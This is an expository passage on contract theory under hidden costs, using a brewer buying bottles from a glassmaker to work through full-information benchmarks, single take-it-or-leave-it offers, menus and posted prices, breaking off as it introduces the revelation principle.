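# Contracting with an agent whose cost is unknown: how a principal with only a prior chooses a contract

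## The principal, the agent and the unknown cost

Contract theory is the part of economics that studies how one party can get work done by another when the two have different interests and different information. The principal designs the contract and pays, and the agent does the work. In one large class of these problems, the agent knows what the work costs him, but the principal has only a probability distribution over his possible costs and must choose a contract based on it.

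Defence ministries face this problem when they buy from a manufacturer whose costs they do not know, and regulators face it when they set terms for a public utility. Laffont and Martimort's textbook *The Theory of Incentives I* (2001), which gives both examples, traces such problems to conflicting objectives and private information. The problem arises only when both are present. If the agent had different aims but no private information, the principal could write a contract that dictated what she would have done herself. If he had private information but shared her aims, he would tell her his cost.

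### Who moves when, and what a contract can depend on

A brewer needs bottles, and only one glassmaker is close enough to supply them. The brewer is the principal ("she") and the glassmaker is the agent ("he"). His cost per truckload depends on the age of his furnace, his fuel contract and his workers' wages, and he knows that cost before they meet. She then makes an offer, which he accepts or refuses. If he accepts, they carry out the deal. Laffont and Martimort use this order of moves for most of their book.

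The offer is take-it-or-leave-it, so the glassmaker cannot make a counter-offer. The brewer also commits to the terms she has offered, which matters because the glassmaker's choice can reveal his cost. Suppose he picks an option that only a low-cost producer would pick. The brewer now knows that his cost is low, and she would like to reopen the deal and pay him less. If he had expected her to do so, he would not have picked that option. The model assumes that she cannot reopen the deal. It also assumes that the two meet only once, so neither can count on later business to reward or punish the other.

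A contract can depend on the quantity delivered, q, and the payment, t, which both parties and the court that enforces the contract can observe. Laffont and Martimort stress how much depends on the court, even though nobody breaks the contract or pays a penalty, because judges, too, may need a reason to enforce what the parties signed. The contract cannot depend on the cost itself. A "cost plus ten per cent" clause would be useless because the glassmaker could report whatever cost he liked and no court could check it.

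Economists distinguish this problem of a hidden type from the problem of hidden effort. With a hidden type, the agent knows something about himself that the principal cannot observe. This is usually called adverse selection, although Laffont and Martimort think "hidden knowledge" describes it better. With hidden effort, usually called moral hazard, the principal cannot observe what the agent does, such as whether he works carefully. She sees only a result that depends partly on luck, so she has to base her payments on results, as in the model in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026). The brewer can count the truckloads, and for now the only thing she cannot see is what they cost to make.

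### The brewer's value and the glassmaker's cost

Let q be the number of truckloads, with fractions allowed, and let money be measured in thousands of pounds. The brewer values q truckloads at V(q) = 10q − q²/2. The first truckload is worth 9.5 to her, each further one is worth less, and she has no use for more than ten. The glassmaker's cost is θq. His cost per truckload, θ, is his type, and it is the only thing he knows that she does not. If he delivers q truckloads for a payment t, he gains t − θq and she gains V(q) − t.

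If the agent refuses the contract, both get zero. The payoff from refusing is called the outside option. Laffont and Martimort set it to zero for every type for convenience, an assumption they call debatable. A glassmaker with a modern furnace may have other customers waiting, which would make refusing worth more to him than to a rival with an old furnace. Laffont and Martimort also start with a fixed cost of production but then drop it, since they use it only to explain why there is one agent and not several.

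The brewer's prior, her probability distribution over the type, is uniform on [2,6]. The probability that the glassmaker's cost is θ or less is F(θ) = (θ − 2)/4, and the density f(θ) is 1/4 everywhere on the interval. She gives a cost between 2 and 3 a one-in-four chance, the same as a cost between 3 and 4. Even a glassmaker with a cost of 6 could make the first truckload for much less than it is worth to her, so trading with every type can produce a gain.

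The principal can offer a menu, a set of quantity-and-payment pairs from which the glassmaker picks one or none. A menu can contain a single pair or, like a price list, list a payment for every quantity.

Both parties are risk neutral, meaning each cares only about the average amount of money it makes. For the brewer, a half chance of 18 is as good as 9 for certain. The assumption matters less for the glassmaker, because he knows his cost before he chooses and the menu contains no lotteries.

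Reducing the brewer's ignorance to a single number is restrictive. It lets her rank the possible glassmakers by cost, with a lower-cost one always able to make an extra truckload more cheaply. In *Monopoly with Incomplete Information*, Maskin and Riley (1984) similarly assume that one buyer's willingness to pay for more is higher than another's at every quantity, and they call this an important simplification. A glassmaker with two unknowns, say a fixed cost of firing up the furnace and a separate cost per load, would not fit into such a ranking.

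### Two readings of the prior

Guesnerie and Laffont (1984), in *A Complete Solution to a Class of Principal-Agent Problems*, allow two interpretations of a cost that is uniform on [2,6]. There may be one agent, in which case the density describes how likely the principal thinks each cost is. Or there may be many agents, in which case the density is the actual distribution of their costs, which the principal knows without knowing any particular agent's cost. The mathematics is the same either way.

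A single glassmaker has one cost, perhaps 4.7, which is not random. The uniform distribution describes only the brewer's ignorance of it. The distribution can instead describe a population if a brewing company has plants in 400 towns, each next to its own glassmaker. About 100 of the glassmakers have costs between 2 and 3, about 100 have costs between 3 and 4, and the company posts the same menu in every town. The expected payoff from one glassmaker is then the average the company earns per town, and multiplying it by 400 gives the company's profit. This works only if the value of bottles in one town doesn't depend on how many arrive in another.

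Maskin and Riley point out in a footnote that whether the seller must be risk neutral depends on how F is interpreted. If each buyer's type is drawn independently from F, profit is random, and maximising expected profit assumes that she is risk neutral. If F is the realised distribution of types in the population, profit is certain and she simply maximises it. They add that a seller who knew the realised distribution exactly could infer the last buyer's type from the choices of all the others, but they doubt that anyone has such exact knowledge.

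The readings also differ over what would show the prior to be wrong. The company with 400 suppliers can compare its prior with the number of suppliers at each cost. The brewer has only one supplier, so she can't make that comparison, and even a reasonable prior may lead her to choose a contract that turns out badly given his actual cost.

Laffont and Martimort combine elements of both. They assume one agent and an objective distribution of his possible costs. Both sides know this distribution, and each knows that the other knows it. With only one agent, it does not matter whether he knows the distribution or what the principal believes. The glassmaker compares the options using only his own cost. In an auction, beliefs would matter, since each bidder has to guess what the others will do.

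### Where the model comes from

Economists wrote about the problem long before they modeled it. Laffont and Martimort begin their history with Adam Smith, who observed in 1776 that masters and workmen have opposed interests when they bargain over wages, and that a wage must at least keep the workman alive. Smith's lower limit on wages is an early version of the participation constraint, the requirement that the agent get at least what he would get by refusing the contract. In their account, Jacob Marschak was the only major economist of the 1950s aware of incentive problems, and he said in 1955 that he would leave them aside. Earlier theorists had taken the rules of exchange as given, but in 1960 Leonid Hurwicz proposed solving for them.

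The model grew out of work on several different subjects. Mirrlees (1971), in *An Exploration in the Theory of Optimum Income Taxation*, studied a government that decides how much a person may consume after tax for each amount of labour supplied. People differ in skill, and each chooses how much to work in response to the tax schedule. Mussa and Rosen (1978), in *Monopoly and Product Quality*, studied a seller who cannot tell buyers with different tastes apart before a sale. The seller posts one schedule of qualities and prices, and each buyer chooses from it. Both papers assume that the distribution of skill or taste in the population is known.

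Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, took the other reading, in which a seller with a single object faces several bidders and the distribution for each bidder is the seller's assessment of what that bidder would pay. Baron and Myerson (1982), in *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, studied a regulator who doesn't know a firm's cost. The regulator sets a price and a subsidy according to the cost that the firm reports, and chooses these rules to maximise a weighted sum of consumer surplus and profit, subject to the firm making no loss and having no reason to misreport. The brewer's problem is similar, except that the buyer cares only about her own payoff, while the regulator gives some weight to the firm's.

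Guesnerie and Laffont then treated the models of Mirrlees, Mussa and Rosen, and Baron and Myerson as a single class. In the same year Maskin and Riley showed that their problem of a monopolist choosing quantity discounts is, after relabeling, the same as that of an employer who pays by the piece and cannot observe each worker's cost of producing output. Research on regulation under unknown costs continues. Amador and Bagwell (2022), in *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*, ask what the regulator should do when subsidies are impossible. Guo and Shmaya (2025) look for a policy that works fairly well in all circumstances without using a prior.

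### What the principal maximises

Suppose the brewer has put forward a menu M. A glassmaker of type θ picks the pair that gives him the largest t − θq, or refuses if every pair would leave him with a loss. Write q(θ) and t(θ) for the quantity and payment he ends up with, both zero if he refuses. The brewer's expected payoff is

U(M) = ∫₂⁶ [V(q(θ)) − t(θ)] f(θ) dθ

and her problem is to find the menu that makes U(M) as large as possible. Ties do no harm. Two options with different quantities can be equally good for the glassmaker at one cost only, and a single cost has probability zero. The payment enters with a minus sign because every pound she pays is a pound she loses. Guesnerie and Laffont also cover principals for whom it drops out, such as a government that does not care how much money passes between it and a firm it controls.

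The methods for ordinary decisions under uncertainty go wrong here, even though the integral looks like any other expected value. If the brewer owned the furnace, bore the cost herself and had to fix the quantity before learning θ, only the average cost, 4, would matter to her. She would choose q to maximise 10q − q²/2 − 4q, which gives six truckloads and an expected payoff of 42 − 24 = 18.

Now suppose the brewer hires the glassmaker and offers him the same plan, six truckloads for 24, which is their average cost. He accepts only if θ is at most 4. Half the possible glassmakers refuse, so her expected payoff is 9 instead of 18. Those who accept have an average cost of 3 per truckload, or 18 for the order, so they keep 6 on average. The brewer based her price on the average cost of all possible glassmakers, but only those with costs at or below that average accept it.

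The brewer does worse because the glassmaker knows his cost before he signs. A risk-neutral glassmaker who had to sign before learning his cost would accept 24, because on average he would break even. Guesnerie and Laffont allow for such contracts by requiring only that the agent's expected payoff be high enough, whereas the brewer has to satisfy each type separately. According to Maskin and Riley, if the agent is infinitely risk-averse, the contract must satisfy each type separately even when he signs early, because he considers only his worst case.

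Suppose the brewer adds a second option, two truckloads for 10, hoping to attract some of the higher-cost types. The glassmaker prefers the large order if 24 − 6θ exceeds 10 − 2θ, so he chooses it if his cost θ is below 3.5. He accepts the small order if his cost is between 3.5 and 5.

| What the glassmaker does | His cost | Probability | Brewer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers 6 truckloads for 24 | 2 to 3.5 | 3/8 | 18 |
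| Delivers 2 truckloads for 10 | 3.5 to 5 | 3/8 | 8 |
| Refuses | 5 to 6 | 1/4 | 0 |

Her expected payoff rises to 9.75. Types between 4 and 5, for whom she added the small order, used to refuse and now bring her 8 each, which adds 2 to the average. But types between 3.5 and 4 have switched from the large order to the small one, which lowers the average by 1.25.

So the brewer cannot go through the integral one cost at a time and choose the best quantity and payment for each, because every type can take any offer she makes. She could do that only if she saw the agent's type before making her offer. Mirrlees ran into the same obstacle with the income tax. The government sets the schedule, people choose their hours in response, and some patterns of work cannot arise under any schedule.

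## The contract when the cost is known

Suppose the brewer sees the glassmaker's cost before she makes her offer. She has to decide how many truckloads to order and how much to pay, and she can choose the quantity first.

When she has q truckloads, a little more is worth 10 − q per truckload to her, which is the slope of V(q) = 10q − q²/2. It costs him θ per truckload to make. While 10 − q is above θ, she can order more, pay him the extra cost and keep the difference. She therefore orders q = 10 − θ, where the two are equal. The model assumes that he accepts any payment that covers his cost, even if he only breaks even, so she pays him θq. If he might refuse to work for no gain, she can add a penny to the payment.

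The whole gain from trade then goes to her:

V(q) − θq = (10 − θ)q − q²/2 = (10 − θ)²/2

From a glassmaker with a cost of 2 she orders eight truckloads for 16 and keeps 32. From one with a cost of 6 she orders four truckloads for 24 and keeps 8. Before she has seen the books, her expected payoff is the average over the prior:

¼ ∫₂⁶ (10 − θ)²/2 dθ = 448/24 ≈ 18.67

This is the complete-information benchmark for the example. Guesnerie and Laffont call the solution for a known type the first best. The second best is the best the principal can do when she knows only the prior, and they treat the expected difference between the two as the loss due to the informational constraints.

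A brewer who owned the furnace but had to fix her order before learning what bottles cost to make would expect a profit of 18. Learning the cost first would let her order more when bottles are cheap and less when they are expensive, but this would raise her expected profit by only 0.67. So not knowing θ would do her little harm if nobody else could take advantage of it.

### Why these contracts fail when the cost is hidden

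Now the brewer can't see the glassmaker's cost. The brewer posts all the known-cost contracts as a menu, one for each cost from 2 to 6, and hopes the glassmaker will pick the one for his own cost. Here are five of them, with the profit each would give a glassmaker whose true cost is 2.

| Contract meant for a cost of | Truckloads | Payment | Brewer's payoff | Profit for a glassmaker with a cost of 2 |
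|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 21 | 24.5 | 7 |
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 18 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 12.5 | 15 |
| 6 | 4 | 24 | 8 | 16 |

An agent whose cost is 2 per truckload makes no profit on the contract meant for him. If he takes the one meant for a cost of 4, he receives 24 for six truckloads that cost him 12 to make, a profit of 12. He earns even more by claiming a cost of 6.

Every other type makes the same choice. A glassmaker with cost θ who takes the contract meant for cost x earns x − θ on each of 10 − x truckloads. If he claims a slightly higher cost, he earns more on each truckload but sells slightly fewer. For any claim below 6, the order is larger than four truckloads and his margin is smaller than 4, so he gains more than he loses by raising the claim. All types therefore choose the last contract in the table and deliver four truckloads for 24. This result depends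 on the range of costs. If costs could run as high as 9, a glassmaker with a cost of 2 would still claim 6, but one with a cost of 4 would claim 7.

The brewer therefore gets 8 from every type, less than the 9 she could expect from the crude offer of six truckloads for 24 or the 9.75 she could expect after adding the small order.

The menu also wastes some of the gain from trade. Four truckloads are worth 32 and cost 16 to make on average, so the two parties share 16 instead of 18.67. The brewer could get the same 8 without this waste by letting the glassmaker choose any quantity q and paying him V(q) − 8 for it. He would keep V(q) − θq − 8, so he would choose the efficient quantity, 10 − θ. Even with a cost of 6 he would accept, since the trade would create a surplus of exactly 8. At every cost below 6, he would be better off than under the menu.

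Armstrong and Sappington (2005), in *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation*, show that with two cost levels, the low-cost type will choose its own contract only if its profit is at least the high-cost type's profit plus the cost difference times the high-cost type's quantity. If costs are 2 and 4 per truckload and the high-cost type's order is six truckloads, the low-cost type must earn a profit of at least 2 × 6 = 12. The known-cost contracts leave both types with zero profit, so they can work only if the high-cost type produces nothing.

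Armstrong and Sappington describe one exception that carries over to bottles. Suppose the cost per truckload is either 2 or 4, and the cheaper process needs a furnace with a fixed cost of 14, while the more expensive one has no fixed cost. The known-cost contracts are now eight truckloads for 30 and six truckloads for 24. A glassmaker with the cheap process who takes the smaller order receives 24 and spends 12 + 14 = 26. One with the expensive process who takes the larger order receives 30 and spends 32. Each would lose 2 by posing as the other, so each picks his own contract and the brewer gets her full-information payoff. A glassmaker who exaggerates his cost per truckload must also understate his fixed cost, and here he loses more from the understatement than he gains from the exaggeration. Neither glassmaker gains by posing as the other for any fixed cost between 12 and 16.

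Armstrong and Sappington consider a regulator who knows a firm's costs but knows less than the firm about demand for its product. If each unit costs the same to make, the regulator can set the price equal to that cost and pay the firm its fixed cost. Neither amount depends on demand, so the firm's private knowledge gives it no advantage.

### A principal who values the agent's profit

Unlike the brewer, the regulator in Baron and Myerson's model also values the firm's profit. He maximises consumer surplus plus α times that profit, where α lies between 0 and 1. Guo and Shmaya (2025), in *Robust Monopoly Regulation*, prove that the regulator's complete-information payoff equals the maximal total surplus, so the same benchmark applies for every α.

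Suppose the brewery belongs to the state and its manager values each pound of the glassmaker's profit at α pounds. If she can see his cost, each pound she pays him above it takes a pound from the public and is worth only α pounds to her. She never gains by this, so she orders 10 − θ, pays only his cost and ends up with 18.67 on average, the same as the private brewer.

The weight α matters once the cost is hidden. If α is 1, the manager does not care how the money is divided, so she can offer the payment V(q) − 8. The glassmaker then chooses the efficient quantity, the two payoffs add up to 18.67 on average, and not knowing the cost does her no harm. Guesnerie and Laffont make a similar point about a government that is indifferent to transfers. If some payment schedule makes every type choose its first-best action, that schedule solves the government's problem. If α is 0, the manager faces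 the same problem as the private brewer, and whatever she leaves to the glassmaker is a pure loss to her.

Taxes can change the full-information benchmark. Raising a pound in tax may cost the public more than a pound, because taxes discourage work and trade. Armstrong and Sappington write the full cost as 1 + Λ pounds and report a rough estimate by Laffont that Λ is about 0.3 in developed countries and well above 1 in less developed ones. The lecture notes *Adverse Selection* show that, in the first best, the regulator then orders until the value of the last unit equals (1 + Λ)θ. At Λ = 0.3 the state brewery would order 10 − 1.3θ truckloads. A glassmaker with a cost of 4 would supply 4.8 truckloads instead of 6, and the average payoff under full information would fall from 18.67 to about 12.65. Hidden costs do not cause this fall, since the manager knows the glassmaker's cost in both cases.

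### A principal who may pay only a share

So far the principal could attach any payment to any quantity. Many real contracts are simpler. Hurwicz and Shapiro (1977), in *Incentive Structures Maximizing Residual Gain Under Incomplete Information*, studied a landlord who sees a sharecropper's harvest but doesn't know his effort, his productivity or how much he dislikes work. In the simplest version of their problem, she can only offer him a fixed share of the harvest.

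Let effort e produce e units of output and cost the worker θe²/2. If he keeps a share s, he chooses e to maximise se − θe²/2, which gives e = s/θ. The landlord keeps the rest of the harvest:

(1 − s)e = s(1 − s)/θ

The type θ only scales this expression, so the best share is 1/2 for every θ, and the landlord's payoff is 1/(4θ). She would choose the same share if she knew the worker's type, so not knowing it doesn't lower her payoff from the best share contract.

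The efficient surplus is the largest value of e − θe²/2, which is 1/(2θ) and occurs at e = 1/θ. A landlord who knew θ and could write any contract would order 1/θ units of output, pay the worker his cost and keep the whole surplus. Under the even split, the worker works half as hard as would be efficient. The landlord gets 1/(4θ), half the efficient surplus, and the worker gets 1/(8θ), a quarter of it. The remaining quarter is never produced. Hurwicz and Shapiro point out that the only efficient share contract gives the worker the entire harvest, which leaves the landlord with nothing.

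With θ uniform on [2,6], the landlord's payoff under the even split averages about 0.069, half the average efficient surplus of about 0.137. She loses the other half entirely because she may only pay a share.

If the rule doesn't bind her, the landlord can do better than 0.069 without learning anything about her worker, because she knows that θ is at most 6. Under the even split, a worker with θ = 6 produces 1/12 and gains 1/48 after his costs. She can therefore require an output of at least 1/12 and pay the worker half of what he grows, minus 1/48. Every type still accepts and works as hard as before, and her average payoff rises to about 0.090. Hurwicz and Shapiro show more generally that once the landlord can put an upper or lower bound on the worker's cost, some other schedule is at least as good as the even split against every worker and better against some.

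*Double-Sided Moral Hazard and the Nature of Share Contracts* (Bhattacharyya and Lafontaine, 1995) explains why real revenue-sharing contracts are often linear and not finely adjusted to the individual agent. Its model has both parties making an effort that the other cannot observe. In the sharecropping example, the share is uniform even though only one side's effort is hidden, but this result depends on the quadratic cost.

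Some restrictions on contracts also do harm only when the cost is hidden. Wei and Zou (2025), in *Regulating a Monopolist without Subsidy*, study a regulator who may tax a monopolist but not subsidise it. If the firm has a constant cost per unit and no fixed cost, a regulator who knew that cost could put a prohibitive tax on any price above it. The firm would then sell at cost, and output would be efficient. When the cost is hidden, a regulator with α = 1 can still reach the efficient outcome with subsidies, as the state brewery did. Wei and Zou find that without subsidies a distortion remains even at α = 1. The regulator can then reward a low-cost firm only by letting it charge more than its cost, which reduces output.

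If the firm also has a fixed cost, the ban on payments matters even under full information. Armstrong and Sappington note that a regulator who cannot pay a single-product firm must let it charge its average cost, since a price equal to marginal cost would leave it with a loss.

### Which benchmark to use

To decide how much to spend on learning the agent's type, a principal should compare her best payoff with and without that knowledge, using only the contracts she can write. The landlord who can pay only a share should spend nothing, since she would offer one half whatever she learned. The brewer, who can post any menu, should be willing to spend up to the difference between 18.67 and her Bayesian optimum, which is the most she can expect when she knows only the prior.

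The efficient surplus is the better benchmark for measuring how much a principal loses with a simple contract, whatever the reason. Alon, Dütting and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Analysis of Linear Contracts*, use it to judge contracts that pay a fixed share when both type and effort are hidden. They also compare those contracts with the most a principal could earn without knowing the type. The efficient surplus is the stricter benchmark, because no contract can earn the principal more.

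A principal deciding whether a menu is worth the trouble may want to compare it with a single contract designed for the worst type, which every type accepts. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025), about a principal who designs statistical tests for agents with private beliefs, compares a menu with both this contract and the full-information outcome. For the brewer, the single contract is four truckloads for 24, which brings her 8. The two-option menu brings her 9.75, somewhat more than the single contract but well below the 18.67 she would get with full information.

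The complete-information benchmark does not affect which contract is best under a given prior. Guo and Shmaya observe that minimising the expected shortfall from the complete-information payoff is the same as maximising the expected payoff, because the benchmark is the same for every policy. The brewer's three offers bring 9.75, 9 and 8, so they fall short of the benchmark of 18.67 by 8.92, 9.67 and 10.67. A different benchmark would change the shortfalls but not their order.

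That is no longer true for a principal who has no prior and judges each contract by its worst case. Hurwicz and Shapiro let the landlord use schedules other than shares. They divide her gain by the most she could have gained had she known the worker's cost, and choose the schedule whose lowest ratio is highest. For the quadratic costs used here, the even split has a ratio of one half against every worker. They prove that, if the cost could be any positive number, no other schedule in a very broad class guarantees her as high a ratio.

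## The best single offer when only a prior is known

The simplest way for the brewer to use the prior is to make one take-it-or-leave-it offer of a payment t for q truckloads. A glassmaker with cost θ accepts if t − θq is at least zero, so his cost must be no higher than the price per truckload, p = t/q. The probability that he accepts is therefore F(p), which depends on the offer only through p.

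The brewer can therefore choose in two steps. She first takes a price as given and asks how many truckloads she would want to buy at it. She has already solved this problem for a known cost, and p now takes the place of θ. She orders q(p) = 10 − p truckloads and gains

S(p) = max over q of V(q) − pq = (10 − p)²/2

if he accepts. Then she chooses the price that makes F(p)S(p) as large as possible.

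### A better deal or a better chance

Suppose the brewing company with plants in 400 towns offers every glassmaker 24 for six truckloads, a price of 4 per truckload. About 200 of them accept. If the company raises the price to 4.04, about four more will accept, because there are about 100 glassmakers for each unit of cost. The company gains about 18 from each of the four, or 72 in all. It also pays 0.24 more to each of the 200 who would have accepted anyway, or 48 in all. The increase is therefore worthwhile, and the company should keep raising the price until the gain and the loss from a further increase are equal.

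For a general prior, a small increase dp in the price adds f(p)dp to the probability of acceptance, and each new acceptance is worth S(p). It costs q(p)dp whenever the glassmaker would have accepted the old price, which has probability F(p). The brewer will also order slightly less at the higher price, but this has no first-order effect on her gain, because she was already ordering the best quantity. At the best price f(p)S(p) = F(p)q(p), or

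S(p)/q(p) = F(p)/f(p)

The left side is the brewer's gain per truckload. The right side is large when many types already accept and few more would join them at a slightly higher price, in which case she should insist on a large gain. When the right side is small, a slightly higher price attracts many new types, and she should accept a smaller gain.

With the uniform prior, F(p)/f(p) is p − 2, the gap between the price and the lowest possible cost. The brewer's gain per truckload is (10 − p)/2. The two are equal at p = 14/3, or about 4.67. At that price, the brewer orders 5.33 truckloads and pays a total of 24.89. Two thirds of the possible glassmakers accept, and her expected payoff is 9.48.

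| Price per truckload | Truckloads | Payment | Brewer's payoff if he accepts | Chance that he accepts | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 21 | 24.5 | 1/4 | 6.13 |
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 18 | 1/2 | 9 |
| 4.67 | 5.33 | 24.89 | 14.22 | 2/3 | 9.48 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 12.5 | 3/4 | 9.38 |
| 6 | 4 | 24 | 8 | 1 | 8 |

The condition holds at only one price here because, as the price rises, the gain per truckload falls and p − 2 grows. If the prior has two humps, for example because many furnaces are modern and many are old, the condition can hold at several prices, and the brewer has to compare the payoff at each.

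In the best order, a truckload is worth 7.33 to the brewer on average, and she offers 4.67 for it. Samuelson (1980), in *First-Offer Bargains*, calls offering less than the value "shading" and shows that a buyer who is more optimistic about the seller's cost shades more. If the brewer thought costs were uniform on [0,6] instead of [2,6], she would offer only 3.33 per truckload.

### Planning for the average cost

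If the brewer knew that the cost was 4, the average under her prior, she would offer 24 for six truckloads. Under her prior, that offer gives her an expected payoff of 9, which is 0.48 less than the best single offer. Most of the loss comes from paying too little. If she paid 27 for the same six truckloads, five eighths of the types would accept, and her expected payoff would be 9.375.

For any fixed offer, the brewer's payoff is the same at every cost up to the price and zero above it. A contract designed for the average type pays that type just enough to break even, so the brewer gets nothing if the cost is even slightly above average.

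*The Flaw of Averages* (Savage, 2002) describes a company that sells a perishable antibiotic. Demand averages 5,000 units a month, so the company stocks 5,000. It sells fewer when demand is low and can't sell more than 5,000 when demand is high, so its average sales are below 5,000. Jensen's inequality explains such cases. In *The Flaw of Averages Trifecta*, Savage states it as a warning that the average value of a nonlinear function is not its value at the average input.

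Planning for the average works when the payoff is a straight line in the unknown cost θ. For example, if the brewer owns the furnace and orders six truckloads, she earns 42 − 6θ. If she must instead buy from a glassmaker who can refuse, her payoff drops at the cost above which the glassmaker refuses.

To find the error, the brewer can work out what the contract she designed for the average type earns on average across all the types in her prior. She forecast 18, but it earns 9. She can then calculate the value of the stochastic solution, a standard measure in planning under uncertainty. *A Multi-Stage Stochastic Programming Approach to Epidemic Resource Allocation with Equity* (2021) defines it as the expected gain from solving the problem with the whole distribution instead of with expected values. It is 9.48 − 9 = 0.48 for the brewer's single offer and zero for the brewer who owns the furnace.

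A second measure is the gain from learning the cost first, which *Scenario-based Stochastic Constraint Programming* (2009) calls the expected value of perfect information. The brewer who owns the furnace gains the 0.67 already found. The brewer who buys from the glassmaker and can make only one offer gains 18.67 − 9.48 = 9.19. A small value for one measure is therefore weak evidence about the other.

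*Multi-Objective Planning for Healthcare Facility Resilience* (2026) applies both measures to plans for protecting healthcare facilities from floods. At budgets of $300 million and $600 million, a plan based on average flood depths could not reduce the floods' impact as much as plans based on the full set of scenarios. Perfect information would cut expected cost by $121 million at a budget of $50 million, but by only $10 million at a budget of $600 million.

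Regret after a single deal doesn't show that the principal made the error, because the best single offer leads to regret too. Roughgarden (2016), in *Revenue-Maximizing Auctions*, points out that a seller will almost always wish afterwards that she had set a different price. The company with 400 towns, however, would see the error in its roughly 200 refusals.

### Making sure that everyone accepts

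A cautious brewer may instead offer 24 for four truckloads, which every type accepts, so she earns 8 for certain. Compared with the best single offer, the last third of the types now also accept, but she earns 6.22 less from each of the others.

How bad each mistake is depends on the width of the prior. Suppose the prior is always uniform and the lowest cost stays at 2 while the highest cost changes.

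| Range of costs | Best single price | Expected payoff at the best price | Payoff when planning for the average cost | Payoff when everyone accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 4 | 18 | 12.25 | 18 |
| 2 to 5 | 4.67 | 12.64 | 10.56 | 12.5 |
| 2 to 6 | 4.67 | 9.48 | 9 | 8 |
| 2 to 10 | 4.67 | 4.74 | 4 | 0 |

When the range is narrow, the brewer should offer a price that every type accepts. Once the highest cost passes 4.67, the best price stops moving, because F(p)/f(p) is p − 2 however high the range goes. Adding costlier types makes a refusal more likely but doesn't change the tradeoff that determines the best price. The two mistaken plans do change as costlier types are added, and the plan that satisfies everyone ends up ordering nothing.

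### Posted prices

The brewer's problem mirrors a seller's. If a seller posts a price r for one object that is worth nothing to her, and F is the distribution of the buyer's value, she expects to earn r(1 − F(r)). In Myerson's example, the buyer's value is uniform between 0 and 100, so the seller should ask 50 and expects to earn 25.

The brewer's condition takes a similar form if V(q)/q, the average worth of a truckload in her order, stands alone on the left:

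V(q)/q = p + F(p)/f(p)

With a uniform prior, this puts the price halfway between the lowest cost, 2, and the average worth, 7.33, while Myerson's seller asks a price halfway between her own value and the buyer's highest one. For a seller with cost c, *Improved Approximation to First-Best Gains-from-Trade* (2022) derives the condition c = p − (1 − F(p))/f(p). The sign differs from the one in the brewer's condition because a seller attracts more buyers by lowering her price, while the brewer attracts more suppliers by raising hers.

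Bulow and Roberts (1989), in *The Simple Economics of Optimal Auctions*, show that the seller's expression is ordinary marginal revenue if the probability of a sale is treated as a quantity, which makes 1 − F a demand curve. The brewer's expression is a marginal cost of buying. To win one more glassmaker, the brewer has to pay him p per truckload and also raise the price for everyone who would have accepted less, which adds F(p)/f(p).

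Bulow and Roberts also have an example in which a buyer's value is uniform between 10 and 30. A seller who asks 10 always sells and earns 10. If she asks 15, she fails to sell a quarter of the time but earns 11.25 on average. If she asks the average value, 20, she sells half the time and earns 10 on average, no more than if she had asked 10. In Myerson's example the average value happens to be the best price, so that example would not reveal the mistake of planning for the average.

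The average can also be a sensible price for a seller who doesn't know the distribution. Kleer, van Leeuwaarden and Noordenbos (2026), in *Personalised versus Posted Pricing from Samples*, study a seller who has seen only n past values. If the distribution has a monotone hazard rate, which rules out tails heavier than the exponential distribution's, posting the sample average guarantees her a fraction (n/(n + 1))ⁿ⁺¹ of what she would earn by charging each buyer his full value. No other rule guarantees more. The fraction is a quarter with one observation and approaches 1/e, about 37 per cent, as n grows. It is calculated for the least favourable distribution in the class. A seller who knows her distribution can do better by using it, as the one facing values between 10 and 30 does.

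### Several suppliers

Myerson's result implies that a seller facing several similar bidders should hold an auction with a reserve price, a minimum below which she won't sell. If the distribution is regular, the reserve equals the price she would post for a single buyer, however many bidders there are.

Suppose a second glassmaker opens near the brewery, with a cost drawn independently from the same prior, and the brewer still wants 5.33 truckloads. She asks both for a price per truckload, gives the order to the lower bidder and pays him the other's bid. Each bids his true cost, because his bid affects whether he wins but not the price he gets. One of them always fills the order, and the price averages 4.67, the expected value of the higher cost. Her expected payoff rises from 9.48 to 14.22. If she also refuses to pay more than 4.67 per truckload, it rises to 14.75.

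So the second glassmaker is worth far more to her than the price ceiling. Roughgarden presents a general theorem by Bulow and Klemperer to this effect. Under a regular prior, a plain auction with one extra bidder earns at least as much as the best possible auction without him, even though the plain auction requires no knowledge of the prior.

Small errors in the price matter little, because expected payoff is flat near its peak. Moving only halfway from 4 to the best price would get the brewer about three quarters of the possible gain. Roughgarden reports that Yahoo did something similar with its search advertising in 2008. It had charged a reserve price of 10 cents for every search term, although the best reserve for many terms was 30 or 40 cents. Ostrovsky and Schwarz ran an experiment in which Yahoo set new reserves halfway between the old ones and the theoretical best, and its auction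 revenue rose by several per cent.

### Why a single price can be enough for a seller

Riley and Zeckhauser (1983), in *Optimal Selling Strategies*, prove that a seller can't beat the best single price by starting high and coming down if the buyer refuses, provided that she can commit to her strategy and buyers are risk neutral. Haggling lets her charge eager buyers more, but it also encourages them to wait for the lower price, and the second effect outweighs the first. The proof does not need a regular prior. Expected profit is linear in the probability of selling to each type, so the seller does best by selling for certain to every type above some cutoff and never to the others.

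They assume that each buyer wants one object, so a seller can offer only the object or a chance of it. The brewer can also order a smaller amount, and her first truckloads are worth more to her than later ones. Four truckloads for certain are worth 32 to her, while an even chance of eight is worth only 24. She therefore values a small order from a high-cost glassmaker more than a chance of a large one with the same expected size, which is why the best menu can bring her 10.67 when no single offer brings more than 9.48.

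## Which menus make each type choose its own option

A menu can bring the brewer more than any single offer, but she has many menus to choose from, and she could also deal with the glassmaker in other ways. She could send him a questionnaire about his furnace, haggle by letter, or make one offer and follow it with another that depends on his reply. The revelation principle simplifies her search. Whatever she can achieve with any of these procedures, she can also achieve by asking him for his cost, on terms that make it best for him to answer truthfully.

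### Asking the agent for his cost

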